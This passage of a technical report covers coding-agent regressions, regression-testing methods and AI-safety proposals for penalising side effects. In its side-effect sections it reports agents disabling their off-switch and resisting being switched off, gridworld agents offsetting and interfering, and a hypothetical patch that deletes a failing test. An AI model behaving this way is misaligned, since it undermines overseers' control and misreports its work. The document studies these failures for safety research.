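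### Twenty requests in a row

Most benchmarks grade a single patch to code that people wrote. In practice, a user may give an agent a series of requests, so each patch builds on the last. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to test agents in this setting. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

A model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and the agent never saw those tests. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by its previous attempt. After each request, the grader ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. The agent did not see the results, and the next request followed even if some tests had failed. A chain counted as complete if the code passed all these tests at the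 end.

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models through every chain eight times.

| Model | Chains completed | Attempts with at least one regression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 42.2% |
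| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 42.4% |

On average, the models completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains. Small risks add up over a chain, so an agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would complete them all without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The models completed an average of 39% of chains without a mistake. The 51% completion rate is higher because it includes chains in which the agent broke something and a later patch happened to repair it.

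The first failure in a chain is the most informative, because all of the agent's earlier work was still passing. A model read the records and assigned a cause to each failure. Regressions were the most common cause of first failures for each of the ten agents and made up 44% of first failures overall, compared with about 11% each for missed requirements and faulty logic. The model labelled another 24% as suspected faults in the benchmark itself. These labels are rough, since two models that labelled an earlier sample agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time. However, counting regressions from the test results alone also gave 44%.

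In 38.5% of first failures, the agent's patch passed every test for the new request (the fail-to-pass tests) and broke only earlier behaviour. A grader that ran only those tests would have accepted all of these patches.

In 85% of these regressions, the broken test covered something the agent itself had built for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. The test was hidden, so the agent could not have run it to catch the failure. A user's agent is in a similar position when it works on a feature that has no tests.

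In one case, Cuadron and Gupta asked GPT-5.6 to make a project's decorators (Python code that wraps a function to add to its behaviour) stackable, so that several could wrap the same function. The agent sensibly searched the project's history for anything it had to keep compatible. It found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. That commit was the agent's own work on an earlier request, and after the redesign two of the hidden tests for that request failed.

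The agent had assumed that nobody relied on recent code yet. That can be a fair guess about an unfinished feature, but a new commit may equally record the user's latest decision. In variant B of the late-fee example, the newest commit in the project shortened the free period, and it is the best evidence of what the library wants.

Agents seldom fixed what they had broken. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. New requests also failed about twice as often on code that already contained a failure. Some of those requests were harder, so the researchers had three of the models try the same requests on the developers' correct code, where the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

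The agents could not reliably find such mistakes by inspection either. In the review experiment described earlier, the ten models' verdicts were right 53% of the time overall, barely better than guessing.

Outside feedback helped more. In a further experiment, the agent was told when a request had failed verification, but not why, and had one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the agent had to guess what was wrong, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

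Cuadron and Gupta tested two models with a message that named the failing tests. One such message helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. An agent can get this kind of information without a person by running the existing test suite, provided the suite covers the behaviour that broke.

A second model reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it. But the benchmark cannot detect damage to behaviour that no test covers, so the true share of regressions is probably higher.

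### Pass rates and regressions

Agents that solve more tasks usually break less, but agents with similar completion rates can differ in how much they break. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 completed almost the same share of chains, yet Fable 5 caused a regression in 40.5% of its attempts and GLM-5.3 in 30.1%. A user who cares most about preserving existing behaviour would have reason to prefer GLM-5.3, which completion rates alone would not show.

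*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. It tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, an open-source library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. Nearly all the tasks asked for a new feature. Scorch's existing tests are unusually strong evidence because most run an operation on random inputs and compare the result with a trusted reference, often another library. A patch passed if it satisfied all the existing tests and any the agent added.

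Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose from 42.7% to 64.8%, and the share of patches that broke an existing test fell from 27% to 16%. Codex running GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass rate, at 58.8%. But it also had the most failures (19) in which the patch passed all the agent's own tests and broke an existing one. An agent can therefore be good at building what it was asked for and still break code that already worked, though these 19 failures are only one kind of regression and don't show that Codex broke the most tests overall.

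Depending on the agent, regressions accounted for 44.1% to 65.4% of failures. The agents were instructed not to run the test suite, so these figures reflect how well they preserve behaviour largely without its feedback.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 404 bugs that each required edits in several places. The agents could run all the tests, and the prompt included an instruction to avoid regressions. The researchers subtracted the number of tests that failed after each patch from the number that failed before it, so a positive result means that fewer tests failed after the patch.

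| Agent | Bugs repaired | Average reduction in failing tests | Patches that left more tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.8% | 2.17 | 1.7% |
| Codex | 87.4% | 2.16 | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 43.1% | −2.10 | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code | 27.0% | −1.50 | 10.4% |

The two agents that repaired the most bugs also did the least damage. The average exaggerates this connection, because every repaired bug reduces the number of failing tests and raises the score. It can also hide regressions, since a patch that repairs three tests and breaks two still counts as an improvement. The last column is better evidence, though it too misses regressions when more tests are repaired than broken. Even in this study there is an exception, as Gemini CLI repaired more bugs than Qwen Code but did slightly more damage by both measures.

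A few patches caused most of the harm. The worst from Qwen Code left 543 more tests failing than before, and the worst from Gemini CLI left 488 more. The models behind these agents date from 2025, and newer ones may avoid failures on this scale. But every agent in the study had a script that ran the whole suite, so it could have found the new failures before finishing by comparing the results from before and after its patch.

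## Recovering behaviour that no test records

No test checks `late_fee` with negative days, so rerunning the tests would not reveal that it had stopped raising an error for them. An agent can run the old function to see how it handles those inputs. Four techniques recover unrecorded behaviour in this way. All four treat the program's existing behaviour as correct, so they also record its faults.

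### Differential testing

Differential testing gives two programs the same inputs and compares the results. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use on compilers: the testers fed the same generated C program to several compilers and treated any disagreement as a possible bug in one of them. An agent repairing code also has two programs to compare, the version before the patch and the version after it. It needs both in a form that runs, and a set of inputs. The steps are:

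1. Keep a copy of the old version.
2. Choose inputs, including unusual ones.
3. Run both versions on every input and record each result or error.
4. Repeat the runs and discard differences that come and go.
5. List the inputs on which the two versions still differ.

Here are the results for three versions of `late_fee` on whole days from −1 to 6. The last is a rewrite that omits the check for negative days.

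| Version | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old function | error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| `< 5` changed to `<= 5` | error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rewrite without the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The small fix differs from the old function only at day 5, which is the change the user wants in variant A. The rewrite also differs at −1. Comparing outputs on eight inputs reveals this difference between the patches, which the project's own tests do not detect.

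The last two rows differ only because one of the eight values is negative. If the agent had started at 0, they would have matched. Testing only whole days also can't distinguish `days <= 5` from `days < 6`. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) explains that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, so any search will either miss some differences or report some that aren't real.

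The agent also has to decide what counts as a difference. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts three cases: both versions raise errors of different types, only one version raises an error, or neither does and the outputs differ. By this definition, replacing the `ValueError` for negative days with a `TypeError` is a difference. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, an earlier tool for Python projects. Testora discards any test on which both versions fail with an error, because such a test has probably misused the program. It would therefore miss the change of error type unless the test itself caught the error and printed it.

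In a large project, the main difficulty is often reaching the changed code, because a patch may alter an internal function that outside code never calls directly. DiffTestGen traces the calls backwards from that function to one that outside code can call, then gives this route to a language model that writes the tests. On 439 pull requests to four Python libraries, DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour in 350, while Testora, running the same model, found one in 251. Giving Testora the route raised its total to 330, while asking it for nearly five times as many tests raised the total only to 277. An agent probably gains more from learning how other code reaches a function than from trying many more inputs.

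Google's engineers use differential testing widely. Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019) surveyed 117 of them for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, and about two-thirds ran their tests on between 1,000 and a million records. The engineers liked being able to check parts of a system they had not changed and did not know well. They complained mainly that the tests took a long time and produced noisy results. Noise is the technique's typical error, because two outputs can differ due to a timestamp or random sampling. They can also differ when both are right, as McKeeman found with C compilers, where the language standard leaves some choices open.

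### Characterization tests

A characterization test records what a piece of code does at present, before anyone edits it. Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, recommends it for code that nobody fully understands. The programmer needs only the code, in a state where a test can call it, and some curiosity about inputs. *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's recipe, which goes like this for the negative-days check:

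1. Call `late_fee(-3)` from a test.
2. Assert something that is surely wrong, such as that the result is `None`.
3. Run the test and read the failure, which reveals a `ValueError`.
4. Change the test so that it expects a `ValueError`.
5. Repeat with other inputs.

The output is a set of ordinary tests. Unlike a side-by-side comparison, they still work after the old version is gone, so they also protect the behaviour from later patches.

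The typical error is to mistake recorded behaviour for intended behaviour. In variant A, a characterization test for day 5 would require a fee of 10, which is the fault the agent is about to fix. Feathers gives a less obvious case, a function that strips formatting tags from text and turns the input `<>` into an empty string. Whether that is a bug depends on what the function is for, and Feathers suggests keeping the test until someone has decided. An agent that adds such tests could leave a comment saying that the expected values came from running the code, so that later readers don't treat them as library policy.

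### Inferring invariants from runs

An invariant is a property that always holds at a particular point in a program, such as "the fee is never negative". Programmers rely on many invariants but seldom write them down. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) presents Daikon, a tool that infers invariants from runs of a program, typically those of its test suite. Daikon records the values of variables at points such as the start and end of each function, checks them against a list of possible properties, and reports those that held every time. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples of these properties, including that a variable is constant, is never zero, stays within a range or has a linear relationship to another variable.

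Suppose the recorded runs of `late_fee` use 0, 3, 5 and 12 days. Daikon might then report that the fee lies between 0 and 10, and that `days` is at least 0. Checking the first property after a patch would catch a version that charged 100. But both the small fix and the careless rewrite satisfy it, even though the rewrite no longer raises the error.

The second property holds only because none of the chosen runs used a negative number. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that weak or incomplete tests make Daikon's results less accurate. An agent that took "`days` is at least 0" for a fact could conclude from Daikon's output that the negative-days check never does anything and delete it, which would be a bad mistake. Invariants are therefore more useful for finding properties to investigate than for showing that code is unnecessary.

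### Recording calls in production

Programs in real use receive inputs that their developers did not think to test. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (Tiwari, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes PANKTI, a Java tool that turns those inputs into tests. PANKTI takes the program's source code, a list of methods (functions that belong to objects) that need better tests, and a period of use to observe. It inserts recording code into each listed method, runs the program, and saves the object, arguments and returned result of every call. It then removes duplicates and writes one test for each remaining call. The test repeats the call and checks that it returns the same result.

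One of the methods looked up font names in PDFBox, a library for PDF files. Seven existing tests ran it, but none failed when its entire body was replaced with `return null`. PANKTI saved 563 calls to this method, 273 of them distinct. Across three projects, PANKTI generated 14,222 tests for 86 weakly tested methods, and testing improved for 53 of them by the researchers' measure.

About 2.4% of the generated tests failed on the same program that produced them. A complex object can change when a tool saves and reloads it, and a test built on the changed copy can then fail even though the code is correct. The recordings also cover only what happened while the program was in use, and in this evaluation the researchers ran the programs themselves in their laboratory. For `late_fee`, a week of real loans might well include one with a bad date, so a recording could show that negative numbers occur.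 However, PANKTI's records can store a returned result but not an error. A Python version would need to save errors too, or it would miss the one behaviour that the report module relies on.

### Required, allowed and forbidden differences

A difference in outputs shows that behaviour changed, but not whether the change was unwanted. Changing `< 5` to `<= 5` produces the same row of outputs in variants A and B, but the difference at day 5 is a regression only in variant B.

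Most patches are supposed to change behaviour, so treating every difference as a mistake would not work. Pradel labelled 164 differences that Testora had found in real pull requests, and 139 of them (85%) were intended.

An agent can use the request, the documentation and the callers (the other code that uses the function) to sort the differences into three groups. A difference is required if the request calls for it. It is forbidden if the documentation specifies the old result or a caller relies on that result, unless the request overrides this. It is allowed if nobody asked for it and nothing depends on the old behaviour.

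| Difference in `late_fee` | Evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 changes from 10 to 0, variant A | The failing test, and documentation that promises five free days | Required |
| Day 5 changes from 10 to 0, variant B | Documentation and the latest commit, which both set four free days | Forbidden |
| Day −1 changes from an error to 0 | The report module catches the error | Forbidden |
| The wording of the error message changes | The report module checks the type of error and never reads the message | Allowed |
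| Day 5.5 changes from 10 to 0 | None, until the agent finds out whether any caller passes fractions | Undecided |

The agent can't assign the last row to a group until it checks whether every caller passes whole days. If they all do, the difference can never occur in practice and is allowed. If the agent can't find out, it can usually choose a narrower patch, here `<= 5`, that removes the difference.

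Testora automates part of this sorting. It gives a language model the pull request's title, description and discussion, the code changes, the documentation of the functions involved and the two outputs. The model answers five questions:

- Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or format?
- Is it due to chance?
- Does the test use only the public parts of the project?
- Are the inputs legal?
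- Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if all five answers indicate a real, unintended change. In one case, a pull request to SciPy was meant to let a function for estimating entropy accept more kinds of array. After the change, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same data. Nothing in the description called for a new result, so Testora reported the difference, and SciPy's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

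With GPT-4o-mini, Testora caught 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of those it classed as unintended were classed correctly. When Pradel asked the model only whether the difference was intended, it caught 91% of the unintended ones, but just 24% of its reports were correct. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may classify differences more accurately. Hu and colleagues applied Testora's classifier to 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference, and it flagged seven as regressions, of which five were real.

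A coding agent may have less information about intent than Testora does, because a pull request normally explains what its author meant to change, while a user's request may contain only a complaint. But an agent can look at callers, which Testora doesn't do. For `late_fee(-1)`, Testora's fourth question could lead it to dismiss the difference because a negative number of days is not a legal input. A search of the project would show that the report module passes negative numbers and depends on how the function handles them.

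### Hardening tests and catching tests

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes two purposes for generated tests. Hardening tests pass on the current version and guard against later regressions, while catching tests fail on the change at hand and so may expose a fault in it.

Either kind can be misleading, so Harman and colleagues call a test strong only if its verdict on the current version is right. A test is a strong regression-catching test if it passes on the version before the change, fails on the version after it, and should fail on that later version. An agent can check the first two conditions by running the test on both versions, but the third depends on what the program is supposed to do.

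One test written from the old `late_fee` expects an error at −1, and another expects 10 at day 5. Both pass on the old function and fail on the careless rewrite. The first is a strong catch in both variants. The second is a strong catch in variant B but a false alarm in variant A, where the fee should be 0.

Tests generated to pass on the current code can catch only regressions introduced by later changes, a limit that Harman and colleagues call the "Regression Only Trap". If an agent rewrote `late_fee` and then generated tests from its own rewrite, it would record `late_fee(-1) == 0` as correct, and the new test would fail if someone later fixed the regression. Generating tests from the old version and running them on the new one avoids this. The old version can't supply expected results for new features, so tests for those need another source, such as a written requirement.

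*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to generate catching tests for risky changes to its own software as engineers submit them. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways that implementing it could go wrong. For each risk, the system makes a faulty copy of the old code and generates a test that passes on the old code and fails on the copy. It then runs these tests on the engineer's change.

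| How the system generated tests | Changes on which a test passed before and failed after |
|---|---|
| From the inferred purpose and its risks | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |
| By treating the change itself as faulty | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| From the old code alone, with no coverage target | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| From the old code alone, aimed at planted faults | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |

Inferring the purpose roughly doubled the share of changes with a failing test, but a failing test shows only a possible fault. Fixed rules and a panel of language models ranked these candidates, which reduced the number people had to review by about 70%. The team then contacted 41 engineers about the most promising ones. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

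Even after this filtering, only about one alarm in five was a confirmed fault. Becker and colleagues consider this acceptable because a false alarm took an engineer no more than a few minutes. The team described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it, rather than sending a failing test to debug. The study gives no figure for the faults the system missed.

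Some of the rules Meta's team wrote would suit a coding agent. If a change is only meant to tidy code, remove unused code or add something new, any difference in existing behaviour is suspicious. A value that becomes empty is also suspicious if no edited line should affect it. Other rules identify false alarms, such as a test that fails because it requires the program to call an internal function a certain number of times. Such a test checks how the code works rather than what it does, so a correct patch may well break it.

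### Hyrum's law

The report module depends on an error that the library's documentation never mentions. This is an instance of Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google. The law, which Feathers discusses in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. Even the time a call takes counts as behaviour, so a faster or slower version that returns identical results can break a program built around the old timing.

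Users' reliance on undocumented behaviour is a strong argument for preserving it. As a new programmer, Feathers fixed a bug and then heard from users who had depended on it and thought it was a feature. Feathers concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, "its own specification", and that programmers need to know when they change its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was right. The damage is also hard to spot in advance. If an agent renames a function, code that uses the old name fails with an obvious error, but according to *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025), tools cannot reliably detect changes in behaviour by analysing code without running it.

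Taken literally, though, Hyrum's law would rule out every bug fix, since someone may rely on the bug. Feathers also points out that users can force unwanted compatibility on maintainers. Most changes that could break other people's programs never do. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier studies, attributes this to most programs that use a library either not using the part that changed or not upgrading to the new version. Only the first reason applies inside a single project, where every caller gets the patch at once.

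An agent that rejected every unrequested change in behaviour would also undo accidental bug fixes. Of the 30 pull requests in which Testora found an unintended change, 19 introduced a bug and 11 accidentally fixed one. One of the 11, in the data library pandas, was meant only to make grouping faster, but it also fixed a crash that occurred when the grouping column had a missing value.

How far an agent should go to preserve untested behaviour depends largely on who can observe it. Only the library's own software calls `late_fee`, so an agent can read every caller and establish that they depend on the error's type but not its wording. It can't do that for a function in a public package like pandas, because it will never see all the code that calls it. In that case, it is safer to leave odd behaviour outside the request alone, even if it looks like a bug, and mention it to the user. If the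 patch has already fixed the behaviour by accident, the agent should tell the user that too, since somebody's program may have been working around it.

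## Penalising side effects: formal proposals and their use for code

An agent that compares outputs or reads callers protects only the behaviour it checks. AI safety researchers have worked on a more general method that subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes its surroundings, so nobody has to list everything it should leave alone. They have mostly tested this in small simulated environments, but the main ideas also apply to code.

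### The side-effects problem

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task does not call for. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and no designer can foresee every such accident. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a place may reflect what people want and disturbing it is more likely to make it worse than better. Changes to working code that a task does not call for are probably harmful on average for the same reason.

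Coding agents often cause side effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases and altered surrounding code that they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. They rarely changed a function's name or parameters.

Deciding what the task called for takes some judgement. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended only if the user did not explicitly request it, a careful agent could have finished the task without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it comes from a plausible misreading or overextension of the request. By this standard, a task may include making a script executable, but it generally does not include letting every user of the machine rewrite the script.

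Most proposals for penalising side effects share a general form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as follows:

total reward = *r(s)* − λ × *d(s, b)*

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *r(s)* is the reward for the task, and *b* is the baseline state for measuring the agent's side effects. The deviation *d* is how far *s* is from *b*, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much the deviation matters compared with the task.

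Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they penalise irreversible actions instead of banning them. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban would rule out the omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

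### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but using it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so the agent is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called interference.

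The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But this baseline can encourage an agent to undo its own good work. In another of the simulated worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

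*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop an agent from undoing its own work to reduce a penalty. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing for that step only. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is therefore penalised only at the moment of the rescue, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. To count delayed effects, such as a vase that will fall off the belt in three steps' time, the agent must also predict what would follow from each choice.

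Some offsetting is desirable, though. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, an open door and a broken vase have become the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

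Each baseline has a counterpart in a repository (a project's stored files and their history), and so does each failure.

| Baseline | In a repository | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The code when the user made the request | A colleague commits a change while the agent is working, and the agent removes it |
| Inaction | The code as it would now be without the agent's edits, including the colleague's change | The late-fee test passes, and the agent then changes `<= 5` back to `< 5` |
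| Stepwise inaction | The code just before the agent's latest edit | The agent disables the negative-days check while debugging and never restores it |

For a single repair, the inaction baseline is probably the best of the three. A user judges the finished patch, so an agent that offset its fix by putting the fault back would fail the task. The agent could still offset the fix's consequences, though. If a correct fix to `late_fee` lowered the library's monthly income, an agent that counted the drop as a deviation might raise another fee to make up for it, even though the drop follows from the fix and the agent should not reverse it.

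Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will crash. Doing nothing is safer in a repository because the files stay as they are when nobody edits them, though there are exceptions, such as stopping halfway through moving a live database to a new format.

The baseline is also easier to obtain for code, because a coding agent can retrieve the old version and run it, whereas a robot has to estimate what would have happened if it had not acted.

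### Three ways to measure deviation

The crudest measure counts every difference from the baseline, like counting changed lines in code. Amodei and colleagues warn that such counts depend heavily on how one describes the world. For example, a spinning fan changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Another simple measure is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. Once it can't, further damage adds no penalty, so an agent that has to make one small irreversible change is not penalised for larger ones that follow. The proposals below avoid this problem by measuring how many options an agent's action removes.

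**Relative reachability**, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, looks at which states the agent could still get to. In a world without chance events, let *N* be the smallest number of steps from state *x* to state *y*, and let γ (gamma) be a number slightly below 1. The reachability of *y* from *x* is

*R(x; y)* = γ^*N*

or 0 if no route exists. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states *y*:

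*d(s, b)* = average of max(*R(b; y)* − *R(s; y)*, 0)

If γ is 0.99 and a state is two steps from the baseline but twelve from the current state, its reachability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.89, which adds 0.09 to the sum before averaging. If the state can no longer be reached, it adds the full 0.98. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, so it is penalised much more than pushing the box along a wall-free path.

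**Attainable utility preservation**, from Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be the most reward the agent could still earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action adds up the changes across all the goals:

penalty(*s, a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ(s, a)* − *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*|

The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty / Σ *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*. Dividing by that sum makes the penalty independent of the units used to score the goals.

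The goals do not need to include the one the designer really cares about, and the researchers chose theirs at random. They reasoned that serious damage gets in the way of many goals at once. For example, a broken factory machine makes it harder to produce almost anything, including whatever the owner will want next.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains in ability. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in their 2018 paper that penalising gains also discourages useful change. For a bug fix, a measure of losses seems more suitable, since adding a helpful test should not count against a patch.

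**The future-task reward**, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, starts from the idea that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place. A broken vase is a problem for anyone who later wants to put flowers in it. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives an extra reward for the later tasks that remain possible:

extra reward = β × Σ *F(i)* × min(*Vᵢ(s)*, *Vᵢ(b)*)

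*F(i)* is the probability that task *i* comes next, and *Vᵢ(s)* is γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state *s*. The weight β sets how much later tasks count. At each step before the current task ends, the agent receives a smaller version of the same reward.

Taking the smaller of the two values prevents interference. Without the agent, the customer would have eaten the sushi, making any later task that involves it impossible, so *Vᵢ(b)* is 0 and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. In a world without chance events, and with every later task equally likely, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The smaller value equals the baseline value minus any shortfall, so maximising the reward means minimising the shortfall. The main advantage for code is that a few later tasks are easier to list than every possible state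 of a program.

### What the experiments found

All three proposals did well in gridworlds, simulated worlds a few squares across. In the five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019, an agent with the complete method got the best outcome every time, and removing one design choice at a time caused the predicted failures. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. As few as five randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent side effects.

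The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support the same conclusion. With the stepwise baseline, agents penalised using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box into a corner. The simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline.

The 2020 paper measures the average number of bad outcomes per run for the future-task reward. In the last world, the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes on the way.

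| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Boxes trapped (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start helped only with the vase. In the last two worlds, the task required an irreversible step, so the agent lost that reward whatever it did and had no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box and coin. An approximation with a small neural network still worked there, but less reliably, trapping about one box per run instead of three.

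These worlds are so small that success in them mostly just shows that the formulas behave as intended. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game where patterns of cells grow and die, with billions of possible states. The agent had a task, such as creating grey cells in marked places, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed the green cells, which did not affect its reward.

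Attainable utility preservation reduced disturbance on all four tasks compared with ordinary training. On two tasks, disturbance fell to 28% and 39% of the ordinary level, and the agent earned more reward. On another, it fell to only about three quarters of that level. On the fourth, it fell to 63%, but the agent earned less reward.

An agent penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state disturbed even less than one using attainable utility preservation on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, it usually earned nothing. A repository that nobody else is editing also changes little by itself, so crude measures of change may work better for code than their theoretical faults suggest.

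Setting λ was difficult in both studies. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and the agent's ability to do anything else, so with λ above 1 the agent never finished its task. In SafeLife, an agent with a high λ stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range can be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in steps from a high value may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. A more practical rule, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, is to choose the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task. For a repair, an agent could first find patches that do what the user asked, then choose the one that spoils the fewest later tasks.

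### Later tasks in a repository

The late-fee example shows how that choice might work. Take variant A, where the documentation promises five free days, and suppose that three things matter later:

- The report module still lists loans with bad dates.
- The fees for days 0 to 4 are unchanged.
- The test suite still detects a program that charges a fee on day 5.

All three hold at the baseline, the code before the edit. The test fails because the suite already detects the fee on day 5. Let the agent earn 1 point if no test in the suite fails, and lose λ times the fraction of later tasks that its patch spoils.

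| Edit | Bad dates listed | Days 0–4 unchanged | Fee on day 5 detected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change `< 5` to `<= 5` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Rewrite the function without the error | No | Yes | Yes | 1 − λ/3 |
| Delete the test | Yes | Yes | No | 1 − λ/3 |

The right edit scores highest for any λ above 0. With the task reward alone, the three edits would tie, since each leaves the suite with no failing test.

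The result depends on which tasks are listed. The report is included only because someone knew that the report module relies on the error. If the agent had not searched for callers, the careless rewrite would also have scored 1. Special-casing day 5 scores 1 as well, because none of the three tasks involves changing the free period later. Adding that task would count against the special case, since a developer would have to find and update two lines instead of one.

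The agent could use random goals to depend less on the list. It could run differential tests on randomly chosen whole numbers, treating each input as a small later task, which could expose the missing error without a search for callers. By the attainable-utility argument, an edit that breaks something important will probably also break something chosen at random, so it makes sense to include inputs that nobody has asked about. This is less convincing for code than for factories, because a program can be wrong on a single input and right on all the others.

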